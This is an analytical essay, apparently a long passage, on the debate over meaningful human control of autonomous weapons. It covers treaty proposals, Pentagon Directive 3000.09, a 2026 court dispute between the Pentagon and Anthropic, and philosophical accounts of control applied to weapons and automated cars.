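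The lists differ on accountability, which Roff and Moyes treat as part of control and Horowitz and Scharre treat as a result of it. They also leave much undefined. *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* complains that nobody knows what meaningful human control means in practice. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), warns that people use the phrase without specifying whether they mean control over weapon systems, over their critical functions or over individual attacks.

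Article 36 replies that "appropriate" or "effective" control would be just as vague until states defined it, and that it always meant "meaningful human control" as a starting point for negotiation. This is a fair defence of a slogan, but a legal rule that soldiers have to follow must be more precise, so the more detailed proposals rely on concrete limits.

### The legal argument

The argument from the law of war has three premises and a conclusion.

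1. IHL requires judgements about particular attacks, in the circumstances at the time.
2. These judgements belong to people, because the law imposes its duties on people and not on machines.
3. People can make such judgements, and act on them, only if they know enough about the particular attack and have some control over it.
4. A weapon must therefore not proceed from one attack to another without a human judgement about each.

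The text of the law supports the first two premises. The 1977 protocol places the duty to take precautions on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and requires them to assess its military advantage. According to Article 36, a machine that strikes anything with the heat pattern of an armoured vehicle is carrying out a process, not applying the law, and a commander has to anticipate the result when judging whether the attack is lawful. The argument therefore does not depend on how capable the machines become, because even a weapon that recognised tanks better than every soldier would have no legal duties.

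Horowitz and Scharre ask what problem an additional rule would solve if a commander can use an autonomous weapon in a way that satisfies distinction, proportionality and every other existing rule.

Supporters reply that the existing rules depend on the word "attack", whose limits are uncertain. One attack may include several strikes on several targets. If an army treated a week-long search of a whole region as a single attack, its commander could approve the operation based on its expected total effects, even if some of the strikes would be unlawful on their own. Roff and Moyes fear that autonomous weapons will broaden the concept in this way until human legal judgement means very little. National reviews of new weapons would not necessarily prevent this, because reviewers would be using the same uncertain term.

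This is a good reason to want a clearer rule, but supporters disagree on what counts as one attack. The ICRC counts an attack each time the weapon selects and engages a particular person or object, so a weapon that destroys five separate tanks carries out five attacks, all of which the commander must assess before launch. Article 36 accepts that one attack may cover several targets, but wants a new human judgement before the next attack begins. The ICRC's reading leads towards limits on what a single activation can do, while Article 36's leads towards requiring a person to decide again at intervals. A treaty could avoid the dispute by directly limiting the area, the duration and the number of strikes.

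### The argument from human dignity

Some supporters would find these weapons unacceptable even if they complied better with the law. Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, bases his case on the human rights to life and due process. *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (Asaro, 2012) starts from the premise that killing is legitimate only if a person with a duty to consider the matter has made an informed decision that it is justified. It adds that an automated process cannot supply this kind of consideration, since it sorts sensor readings by whether they fit a profile. Asaro concludes that nobody may delegate to a machine the authority to initiate lethal force, even against someone whom a soldier could lawfully have killed. He applies the same principle to policing, border control and guarding prisoners.

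Kahn (2022) calls this view "Prohibitionism" and quotes Asaro's appeal to "human morality, dignity, justice, and law". *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (Sharkey, 2018) names Heyns among the others who argue from dignity. Heyns (2017) stresses that a computer, not the person who activated the weapon, determines when to use force and against whom. Human Rights Watch adds that algorithmic bias could make errors more common for some groups than for others.

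An artillery shell does not consider its victims either, and gunners have long killed people they never saw. A soldier may not suffer a greater indignity when a sensor rather than a distant gunner selects the target. A rule that reserved this decision for people could also lead to more civilian deaths if engineers managed to build robots that were more cautious than soldiers and reliably followed the law. In 2011 Jakob Kellenberger, then president of the ICRC, said that engineers could program a robot to behave "far more cautiously on the battlefield than a human being", although he doubted that they could make it comply reliably with the law.

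Defenders of the dignity argument can answer that a gunner, or the officer who gives the order, has at least decided to attack the people in a particular place at a particular time. With an autonomous weapon, perhaps nobody has made that decision. *Crimes of Dispassion* adds that these weapons dehumanise their users as well as their targets, as killing becomes an authorised routine and moral restraint weakens. Evidence about how people behave could support or refute that claim, but it could not settle whether a machine's choice is an indignity in itself. Anyone who accepts Asaro's premise must be willing to uphold it at the expense of some additional deaths if the machines turn out to be more accurate than soldiers.

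The argument also extends further than many supporters want. A tank has a crew, so a weapon that recognises tanks also kills people by sorting. The ICRC would nevertheless allow such a weapon under strict limits. Its position paper distinguishes people from objects mainly on legal rather than ethical grounds. A soldier can become a protected person within seconds, for instance by surrendering or losing consciousness, while a tank remains a military object for much longer. To a sensor, a soldier who puts down a rifle and raises both hands may look much like one who is about to shoulder it and shoot.

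### Unpredictability, proliferation and escalation

The practical argument begins with the premise that armed forces cannot foresee everything an autonomous weapon will do. In war, the weapon will face jamming, deception and situations its designers never tested. A software error can recur in every copy of a weapon, whereas one soldier's mistake is usually not repeated by others. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* lists failures that cascade "at machine speed" among the military concerns.

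A second premise is that the weapons will spread. The ICRC expects that police forces, armed groups and terrorists may also acquire autonomous weapons that target people if anyone develops them. Human rights law allows the police to use force only as a last resort, and the ICRC thinks these weapons probably could not meet that standard.

The third premise is that the weapons make wars easier to start. Asaro argues that governments face less political risk when they send machines instead of soldiers, and that a system able to open fire by itself could begin or escalate a conflict that no leader had chosen. He compares this to the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when automated trading systems accelerated a fall of 1,000 points, or 9 per cent, in the Dow Jones index. Supporters conclude from these premises that states should set binding limits before armed forces come to depend on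 the weapons.

Sceptics can object that armed forces already have good reason to avoid weapons they cannot control, and that a treaty would not restrain terrorists or rival states that refuse to join. Horowitz and Scharre accept that armed forces have this incentive but think fear of falling behind an enemy could push them to take greater risks. Article 36 expects a ban to create a stigma that makes even states outside the treaty less likely to develop the weapons.

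The ICRC cites the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines, after which the number of victims fell sharply. It concedes that mines have not been eliminated, partly because military powers are reluctant to give them up before their adversaries do. It considers the 1868 ban on certain exploding bullets and the 1995 ban on blinding lasers more complete successes. States adopted both bans before anyone used the weapons in battle. That precedent fits autonomous weapons that target people better than those that target radars or warships, because armed forces already use weapons of the second kind.

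### A treaty in two tiers

Some supporters of a treaty want to ban only certain autonomous weapons. The ICRC, for example, proposes that states prohibit two kinds and restrict the rest.

The first prohibition covers weapons whose functioning and effects the user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The ICRC compares their use to blind firing. It is concerned about some swarms and about weapons that use machine learning, especially if their behaviour can change after activation. Since modern image recognition generally relies on machine learning, the ban's scope would depend heavily on what "sufficiently" means.

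The second prohibition covers weapons designed or used to target people directly. The ICRC's proposed wording of August 2026 borrows from the landmine ban. It applies to weapons triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact" of a person, and to any target profile that represents people. Human Rights Watch supports this ban and wants another on all systems that inherently lack meaningful human control, whatever their target.

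All other autonomous weapons would be subject to a combination of limits:

- **Targets:** only *military objectives by nature*, such as tanks, military radars and warships
- **Duration and area:** a restricted time and a restricted space
- **Scale:** a maximum number of strikes
- **Situation:** only places where there are no civilians or civilian objects
- **Supervision:** as far as feasible, a person who can supervise effectively, intervene in time and deactivate the weapon, or failing that a mechanism by which the weapon destroys or disables itself

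The limit on targets excludes objects that are military only because of their location or how an army uses or plans to use them. A bus is a lawful target while it carries soldiers to the front, but not once it returns to its normal route. A person can keep track of this change, but a sensor that recognises buses by their shape cannot.

Existing treaties contain similar limits. A 1907 convention requires certain sea mines to become harmless once their user loses control of them. The 1996 rules on landmines provide for fences, monitoring and a limited working life. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts some weapons from its ban if, among other conditions, they contain fewer than ten submunitions and each can detect and engage a single target object. So states have already accepted a numerical limit on a weapon that finds its own targets. They have been more hesitant about autonomous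 weapons. The draft before them in August 2026 included neither the ban on targeting people nor the limit to military objectives by nature, but the ICRC still considered it a sufficient basis for negotiations.

### How the limits would apply to an anti-tank munition

A *loitering munition* is a drone that carries a warhead and circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. Suppose a commander wants to stop a column of tanks and has twenty of these munitions, which attack anything that matches their stored profile of a military vehicle. They can search a 20-by-20-kilometre area for six hours. If she launches them all without further limits, she will know very little about what they will hit, beyond roughly what they are looking for.

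The first rule is a ban on unpredictable weapons. If the way the software identifies a tank can change during the flight, she can learn little about the final hour from tests done before launch. If the software is fixed and engineers have tested it in similar terrain, she may know, for example, that it sometimes confuses tanks with tracked excavators, and she can check whether any excavators are in use nearby.

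Next, she narrows the profile from military vehicles in general to tanks. With the broader profile, a civilian lorry shaped like a troop carrier could trigger a strike. If a user could reasonably expect this to happen and activates the weapon anyway, the ICRC considers it an indiscriminate attack. She can be fairly confident that anything correctly matching the narrower profile will be a military object when the munition strikes. She must still consider recognition errors and tanks whose crews are trying to surrender.

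The longer a search lasts, the more the situation can change. A refugee convoy travelling at 30 kilometres an hour can cover 180 kilometres in six hours but only 10 in twenty minutes. She would therefore have to know about traffic across much of the country for a six-hour search, but only in the target area and a belt of about 10 kilometres around it for a twenty-minute one. If she also reduces the area to 4 by 4 kilometres, one twenty-fifth of its original size, a reconnaissance drone can examine most of it shortly before the launch.

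A cap on the number of strikes limits the harm she must be prepared for. Suppose each strike has a one in twenty chance of hitting the wrong object, independently of the others. With twenty strikes, the chance of at least one error is about 64 per cent. With three it is about 14 per cent. The errors may not be independent, because all the munitions run the same software and could make the same mistake about the same kind of excavator, and a cap of three would then matter even more. The cap also forces her to reconsider before ordering more strikes. If the first three hits have stopped the column, destroying a fourth tank may bring much less military advantage, and harm to civilians that was proportionate before may now be excessive.

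The limit on situations allows her to use the munitions in an empty valley but not at the edge of a town. The recognition software is no more accurate in the valley, but its mistakes are less likely to kill a civilian. Supervision helps with events she could not foresee. If a crew climbs out of its tank with raised hands, an operator who sees this on a video link can call off the dive. If the enemy jams the link, the operator can do nothing, so the munition should disable itself when it can no longer serve its purpose. Until then, the crew's safety depends on the limits she set before the launch.

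These limits reduce the military value of the munitions, which cannot wait all afternoon for tanks that may appear at dusk, or search far behind the front where nobody has recently checked for civilians. An army that fears a larger opponent will want to do both. The ICRC does not specify how many minutes, square kilometres or strikes a treaty should allow. Article 36 considers a weapon that attacks a group of fighting vehicles spread over a wider and wider area, and asks at what point the commander knows too little to make a legal judgement. It admits that neither existing law nor its own list of elements provides an immediate answer. It notes that a commander may understand a large area of sea better than a smaller area of land, so a single figure for every environment would probably be too strict for one or too lax for the other.

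## The case that existing law is enough and states should choose the form of control

Governments that see no need for a treaty argue that each state should decide, within existing law, how people control its weapons. Le Poidevin (2026), in *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*, counts the United States and Russia among them.

### Lawful effects and fixed forms of control

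IHL binds the users of every weapon, whatever technology it contains. A commander already breaks the law if she launches an autonomous weapon without good reason to think it can tell soldiers from civilians, just as she would if she shelled a town at random. The rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to her attack, but they don't specify when a person must press a button. The US government therefore wrote in a working paper for the August 2018 Geneva talks that the key issue is whether machines help carry out the intentions of commanders and operators.

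The second part of the argument is that requiring a fixed form of control could lead to more civilian deaths. Suppose enemy tanks have entered a village and are jamming all radio links. An army could shell the village with unguided artillery, or it could send a munition that recognises tanks and disarms itself if it finds none. A rule that a person must approve each strike would forbid the munition, because the jamming would cut it off from its operator. The rule would still allow the artillery, because a gunner fires every shell, even though many shells would miss the tanks and hit houses. Another American working paper from 2018, on the humanitarian benefits of these technologies, gave self-destructing munitions and automated target recognition as examples of autonomy that can reduce harm to civilians.

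The example also counts against the ICRC's proposal, which would allow the munition only where there are no civilians. But the example assumes the army will attack the village anyway. If the shelling would be indiscriminate or disproportionate, existing law already forbids it, and the lawful alternative to the munition may be to wait until the tanks leave.

Supporters of a treaty also reply that states banned landmines and blinding lasers even though the general rules of IHL already applied to them. They say states did so because general rules leave each user to judge their own case. Austria's delegate made a similar point in September 2026, according to the United Nations' machine-made transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria wants legal clarity and fears that a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations" would undermine the law.

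### Where the opponents of a treaty differ

At the same meeting, Russia's delegate saw no convincing argument for any new restriction or prohibition. Russia accepts that human control is important for compliance with IHL, but wants states to choose the "specific forms and methods" of that control. It also expects autonomous weapons to bring large humanitarian advantages.

The United States was more willing to develop the rules. Its delegate wanted experts to clarify how IHL applies to these weapons, what measures states should take to comply, and when a modified weapon needs a new legal review. The delegate also wanted governments to share information voluntarily about their own practice. These proposals partly address the complaint that terms such as "attack" are uncertain, but a voluntary exchange gives no state the right to demand that another change its practice.

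India wanted more time for discussion and warned against stigmatising new technology, whereas Article 36 hopes that a ban would create a stigma. Singapore shares the aspiration for binding rules but considers a treaty premature, and hardly effective, if the states best able to build the weapons stay outside it. China is harder to place because it publicly supported a ban in 2018, but *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) describes China's criteria for the banned weapons as technologically and logically implausible.

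That September, all these governments joined the consensus on a non-binding text affirming the need for human control and judgement. They disagree with Austria mainly about who decides what that means for a particular weapon, and whether anyone else can hold them to it.

### The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09

The United States has had its own written policy since November 2012, when Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued Directive 3000.09. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the Pentagon last updated it in January 2023.

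The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires designers to build weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate", and American diplomats have argued that no single level suits every weapon and situation. The choice of "judgment" instead of "control" also matters, because a commander can exercise judgment in deciding to launch a weapon without being able to control it afterwards.

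The directive therefore does not require a person in the loop. It covers weapons that need no operator once activated, and sets out how the Pentagon may approve them. Officials sometimes suggest that a person is required. In June 2026 one told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop".

Some of the directive's requirements resemble the limits that supporters of a treaty want. A weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must break off or request more input from an operator. Operators must be able to see the system's status and have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. But the Pentagon, rather than a treaty, sets the limits on time and area. The directive also defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks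 to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not to the lowest level possible.

Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the weapons enter service. The first reviewers are the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check that the design leaves room for human judgement, accounts for risks to anyone who is not a target, and has passed a preliminary legal review. For the second review, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The reviewers then look for proof from tests under realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures, and for evidence that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. A substantial change to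 its algorithms, targets or environment triggers a new review.

Four groups of weapons are exempt from this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which are meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected
- supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or other platforms with people on board against sudden or massed attacks, and that target only equipment
- supervised weapons that protect deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles, again only against equipment
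- weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment, for example by jamming it

Semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons differ less than their names suggest. The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon can select a "specific target group", such as one formation of tanks, and leave the munitions to find the individual vehicles. If the commander with twenty loitering munitions sends them only against a column she has already located, they can count as semi-autonomous and skip the senior review. If the army also intends them to look for any tank of a certain model, they need the review, because a type of target is not a specific group.

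The revised directive doesn't ban any weapon, as an official told Breaking Defense (2023). The deputy secretary can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. Outsiders can't easily tell how strict the reviewers are, because the Pentagon would not discuss the review of any particular weapon with DefenseScoop (2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) asked for transparent reviews and limits on waivers, and noted that the directive doesn't cover the CIA, which has used armed drones extensively. Legislators have since drafted a rule, reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory, that would require the defense secretary to tell Congress about a waiver within 30 days and explain why it was issued.

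On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September and to review the new version every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The annual review is new, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The memorandum calls for military AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. A person who only corrects the weapon after a bad strike might meet that definition.

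Opinions on the rewrite differed. An article in Just Security argued that the directive needed sharper definitions but no overhaul. The civil liberties group EPIC wrote in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum paid only "lip service" to constitutional rights. Michael Horowitz, who wrote about meaningful human control with Scharre and later oversaw the 2023 revision, told NOTUS that he was not very worried about the update because he trusts the armed forces to want reliable weapons. That incentive does more to prevent weapons from missing the commander's intended targets than to prevent weapons that work as intended from harming civilians nearby.

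### Arkin's argument that machines could be more humane

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, did much to develop the claim that autonomy can spare civilians. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), he argued that robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, though not necessarily perfectly. A robot doesn't need to shoot first to protect itself, so it can wait until it is more certain about a target. It doesn't panic or take revenge. It may also combine information from several sensors faster than a person can, and report abuses that soldiers would keep quiet about.

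His evidence about soldiers came largely from a US Army mental health survey of troops in Iraq in 2006. Only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that troops should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. About a tenth reported mistreating non-combatants or damaging property unnecessarily, and those with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to have mistreated people.

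Arkin designed an "ethical governor" for the robots, software that sits between the decision to fire and the weapon. It blocks an attack unless at least one of the mission's rules requires the attack and none forbids it. It then searches for the weapon and firing position that would do the least harm to civilians and their property, and holds fire if even the best option would do too much harm. Arkin and his colleagues tested a prototype in computer simulations. In one, a drone found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery, and the governor blocked the attack because a rule protected the site.

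The survey is good evidence that soldiers under stress break the rules, but the simulation does much less to show that robots would follow them. The programmers had entered into the governor the location of the cemetery and the identity of the people standing in it. In a real war the machine would have to work this out from its sensors, and distinguish a fighter from a farmer who carries a rifle to protect his goats. AI has advanced a great deal since 2009, which makes Arkin's forecast more plausible. But supporting his claim would require a comparison of the civilian harm caused by autonomous weapons and by soldiers on similar missions, which armed forces have not published.

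Arkin's comparison also leaves out some alternatives. A drone pilot thousands of kilometres away is in no danger either, so an army can remove much of the soldier's fear while keeping the soldier's judgement. The ethical governor could also check human decisions, stopping a soldier from firing at a protected site but never firing by itself. To justify full autonomy, Arkin's supporters would have to show that the machine does better alone than a person does with its help. They might be able to show this where a person has no time to respond, or where the enemy jams the link.

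Even if Arkin is right about what robots could do, governments may still have reason to change the rules. Arkin himself supported a moratorium on deploying lethal autonomous systems until they could meet his standard. Asaro's objection to machines deciding to kill also applies however accurately they aim.

### Control through the targeting process

Merel Ekelhof, a legal scholar who studied how air forces choose targets, argued in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that it is misleading to picture a single operator facing a single machine, as many people in the debate do. In a NATO-style operation, the commander sets objectives, staff identify and check possible targets, and analysts compare weapons and estimate harm to civilians. The commander then approves the targets and assigns forces, crews plan and fly the mission, and staff assess the results.

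A pilot may release a satellite-guided bomb through thick cloud over an enemy compound without ever seeing the building, relying on coordinates from other people. If we consider only the moment of release, she has little more control than someone who presses a button whenever a light bulb goes on. But an intelligence officer may have watched the compound for weeks, a lawyer has advised on the strike, and an engineer has picked a fuse that limits the blast. Ekelhof argues that people exercise meaningful control through this whole process, and that understanding how autonomy changes control requires looking at every stage.

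This supports the American and Russian view in one respect. If dozens of people share control over an ordinary air strike, a treaty that requires one operator to have all of it would demand more of that operator than armed forces do now. Operations also divide the work differently, so a single formula would fit some of them badly.

The reply is that in a planned air strike the bomb hits the compound that people chose, whereas an autonomous weapon selects its targets after the targeting process has ended. Staff can therefore examine only a type of target and the area in which the weapon will search. Roff and Moyes would still require someone to control each attack. The process is also much less thorough when troops under fire call for help, since nobody has watched the target for weeks. When many people each contribute a little, each may assume that someone else has made the important check.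 Ekelhof's account is accurate about planned air strikes, but a state that relies on it has to show which person, at which stage, knows enough about what an autonomous weapon will hit.

### Human command instead of human control

Hepworth and colleagues would go further and replace "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human command". In their view, "control" implies that machines have little autonomy and that people manage them in detail, which limits what an army can gain from more capable machines.

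The distinction between command and control comes from military doctrine. Australia's armed forces describe command as a combination of responsibility, authority, accountability, decision-making and leadership. Control is narrower. It is authority over part of what a subordinate organisation does in carrying out orders. Many Western armies practise *mission command*, in which a leader explains the purpose of an operation, sets the acceptable risk and the desired result, and trusts subordinates to work out the details. A captain might tell a platoon to keep a bridge open until midnight and leave the lieutenant to decide where to place the guns. Under human command, an officer could give a group of robots a similar order.

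The proposal describes fairly well how one person could direct many machines without approving each movement. It also keeps responsibility with a commander, which may appeal to governments that dislike the word "control". But the comparison with the lieutenant is its weak point. He has his own legal duties, including a duty to refuse a clearly unlawful order, and can go to prison if he carries one out. He also understands things the captain never mentioned, such as that keeping a bridge open does not include shooting a family who stop on it. The captain trusts him because they share training and she has seen his competence herself. Hepworth and colleagues rate several principles of mission command as both "yes" and "no" for machines, depending on the context.

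Until machines can meet those conditions, "command" would be a looser standard than "control". An officer who gives robots a broad mission would need to know what they might strike in as much detail as the commander with twenty munitions, but would probably know less.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The view that states should choose the form of control leaves open who within the state should choose. In 2026 that question led to a court case between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models.

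On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed two restrictions, which Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) describes as bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. MeriTalk reports that President Trump responded by ordering federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic, and that Hegseth declared it a supply-chain risk. That label keeps a company out of defence contracts.

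Anthropic called this illegal retaliation, while the government defended it as a lawful national security measure. Because the Pentagon had used two statutes, the company sued in two courts. On 9 March it asked the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, to review the designation under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). It filed the other case in a federal court in San Francisco.

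The courts disagreed. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic and criticised the Pentagon, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026). Her order stopped the government from enforcing its wider ban on Claude. On 8 April three judges in Washington refused to suspend the designation before them, although they thought Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported. For the time being, other agencies could use Claude, but contractors could not use it in their work for the Pentagon. At a hearing on 19 May, two of the three judges questioned whether a court could second-guess Hegseth at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk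 Label* (2026).

The later rulings split the same way. In August the California court found that the designation it was reviewing was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation, two to one. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

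### Who sets the limits

If existing law is enough, "any lawful use" is a sensible contract term, and a supplier that wants further restrictions is replacing the decisions of an elected government with its own. Officials can also argue that a company might switch off or alter a system during a war. Under the June memorandum, agencies must make sure that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of AI that the armed forces depend on. As far as the law allows, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy, though exceptions can last up to a year.

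On the other hand, a maker may know better than its customer where a model is unreliable, and refusing to supply a product for one purpose is different from sabotaging it in use. A contractual limit can also work before anyone is harmed. But it covers only that company's product, and the Pentagon can buy from a competitor with looser restrictions. The company can also drop its restrictions without asking anyone.

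The judges decided questions about free speech and the government's power over its suppliers, and did not have to decide how much human control a weapon needs. Directive 3000.09 addresses that question within the armed forces, but the Pentagon wrote it and can rewrite or waive it.

Congress could make the rules harder to change. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would put "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the directive's review process into law. According to Liang, the draft would also require that operators be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control if it fails, and that the system keep records of how it selected targets. The Pentagon would have to log failures and near misses, and could not use AI to decide on the launch of a nuclear weapon. The draft also urges the Pentagon to make the most of the technology.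 Horowitz told NOTUS that Congress could make a real difference by giving people the central role in decisions to use force. The version that the House Armed Services Committee approved on 5 June only tells the Pentagon to update its own directive with many of the same issues in mind, and leaves more of the details to the department.

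## The case that control belongs in the design of the whole system

In Ekelhof's account of air strikes, many people share control, and most of them never touch the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, take a similar view of autonomous machines in general. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, they argue that people can control a machine without operating it. Someone in the loop may lack the information or training to change anything that matters, while a distant designer or legislator may already have decided how the machine behaves. Control therefore depends on the whole system: the machine, the people who make and use it, and the roads, rules and training around it. They intend this account to close responsibility gaps, in which a machine does harm and nobody can fairly be blamed.

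### Guidance control

The account adapts a theory of moral responsibility that John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in 1998. They called the kind of control that moral responsibility requires "guidance control". It depends on the mechanism that produces the action, which is ordinarily the person's own way of deciding. This mechanism must respond to reasons, so that in a broad enough range of situations the person recognises strong reasons for or against an act and behaves accordingly. The person must also have made the mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it.

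Someone with agoraphobia may see a stranger collapse in the street, know that they ought to help, and still be unable to leave the house. Their decision-making mechanism does not respond well enough to reasons. A brainwashed person may respond well to reasons, but the reasons are somebody else's. A person who settles an important question by tossing a coin is still responsible for the result, because they knowingly chose a random mechanism.

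On this theory, responsibility does not require a special human power to escape outside causes. If it did, handing any decision to a machine might end human responsibility for that decision. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that a person's decision-making mechanism can include tools and machines as well as the brain. A driver then acts partly through her automated car, and the two conditions for guidance control apply to the driver and car together. Readers who doubt that a car can be part of how a person decides could still accept the two resulting conditions as standards for good design.

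### Tracking and tracing

A system meets the *tracking* condition if it demonstrably and verifiably responds to the human moral reasons and the facts that are relevant in the circumstances. The idea comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, and the test is what the system would do if those reasons or facts were different. If a weapon's sensor reports that there are no children near a target, it tracks that fact only if it would have reported children had there been any. The weapon must also behave differently if the commander's moral reasons change.

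Good results alone do not prove tracking. In one experiment, software learned to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies by looking for snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Tracking does not have to be perfect, however, and designers may have to set a threshold of reliability for each purpose.

A system meets the *tracing* condition if at least one person involved in designing or using it understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately blame them for those effects. The name comes from cases like that of a drunk driver, who cannot control the car properly when it crashes but whose responsibility traces back to an earlier decision to drink. With complex machines, the earlier decision may be someone else's. A pilot should check beforehand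 that the aircraft's automatic systems will let her do her duty, but engineers and inspectors must first make that check possible.

*Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) describes a car that can normally complete a whole trip by itself. The driver must stay alert and take the wheel when the car flashes a message and sounds an alarm, but the car does not monitor whether she is alert, and the maker's advertising emphasises how much the car can do alone. Suppose she is travelling at 100 kilometres an hour when roadworks shift her lane, and the car does not recognise the temporary markings. If the alarm sounds two seconds before the car would reach the barrier, she has about 55 metres in which to look up, understand the problem and steer.

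The car can meet the tracing condition here without meeting the tracking condition. The maker's head of safety may know that the car misses temporary markings, accept that people would rightly blame him for a crash, and approve the car anyway because he expects drivers to cope. Investigators can trace the crash to him, but the car still does not respond to anyone's reasons for avoiding the barrier.

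Conversely, a car can track the right reasons even though nobody meets the tracing condition. A later model might handle roadworks well and stop on the hard shoulder if the driver ignores the alarm. But if the software came from a supplier that has since closed, perhaps nobody left understands what it can do or when it might fail.

In a more ordinary failure, no one person has all the necessary understanding. The engineers know about the markings but think the driver is responsible because she accepted the terms of use. The driver knows she is responsible but has concluded from the advertising that the car can cope. Neither meets both parts of the tracing condition, so the crash cannot be properly traced to anyone. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between the programmers of a weapon and the commanders who use it. The remedy includes better training and licensing as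 well as better software.

The road authority could also help by keeping such cars out of roadworks or giving them a separate lane. On this account, changing the surroundings is a legitimate way to improve control, because a car kept away from cyclists does not have to respond to them.

### Whose reasons the car follows

The tracking condition requires that the reasons be human but does not specify whose reasons count. With an automated car, the driver wants to get home, the maker wants a car that sells, and the traffic authority wants everyone to keep to the speed limit. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that the car should obey all the traffic rules and sometimes follow unwritten conventions of the road, but possibly not a driver's personal interpretation of either.

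In *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, Calvert (2025) credits Mecacci and Santoni de Sio with a key step towards sorting these reasons, which was to arrange them on a scale from near to distant. The nearest reasons are simple and close in time to what the car does, such as the driver's intention to brake or steer left. The driver's plan to get home safely is more distant, and traffic laws and society's values are more distant still. Drivers typically hold the near reasons, while legislators and the public hold many of the distant ones.

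A car can respond perfectly to near reasons and still fail to respond to distant ones. If the driver had braked before the roadworks, the car would have stopped. But she did nothing because she trusted it, and her plan to get home safely had no effect on what it did. To respond to that plan, the car would have had to detect that she was not watching and slow down in time. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more automation can sometimes give people more control, contrary to the assumption that every task a machine takes over leaves its user with less.

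They also suggest that a car could follow the nearest reason that does not conflict with a more distant one. If the driver accelerates towards the barrier, the car brakes, because her plan is to arrive safely. If she wants to do 130 where the limit is 100, the car follows the law instead. This rule favours safety and the law over the driver's freedom. Designers could choose a different rule, because the scale sorts the reasons without determining which should take priority.

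### Four properties for engineers

Engineers cannot directly test whether a car responds to "relevant moral reasons". Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, including van den Hoven, therefore proposed four more concrete properties. They developed these by discussing and grouping ideas from engineering, computer science, philosophy, ethnography and design, not through experiments.

Car makers already define the technical conditions in which an automated car may operate, such as certain roads and weather. The group would add a moral operating domain, which sets limits based on what the system ought to do as well as what it can do. A hammer, for instance, can be used as a weapon but ought not to be. A digital boundary could keep the car out of the roadworks. Moral boundaries are harder to enforce because people disagree about them, so the group wants people, not software, to decide when a system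 may cross one.

The driver and the car's software each need an adequate model of the task and of what the other can do, and the two models need to be compatible. It is dangerous if the driver believes the car is steering while the software treats her as the one in control.

**Enough ability and authority.** Responsibility should not exceed a person's authority to control the system, and authority should not exceed their ability:

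ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

The driver at the roadworks has full authority to take the wheel, but she may not be able to do so in two seconds. Holding her fully responsible would break the rule. The maker could restore the balance by giving her an earlier warning or by accepting more of the responsibility.

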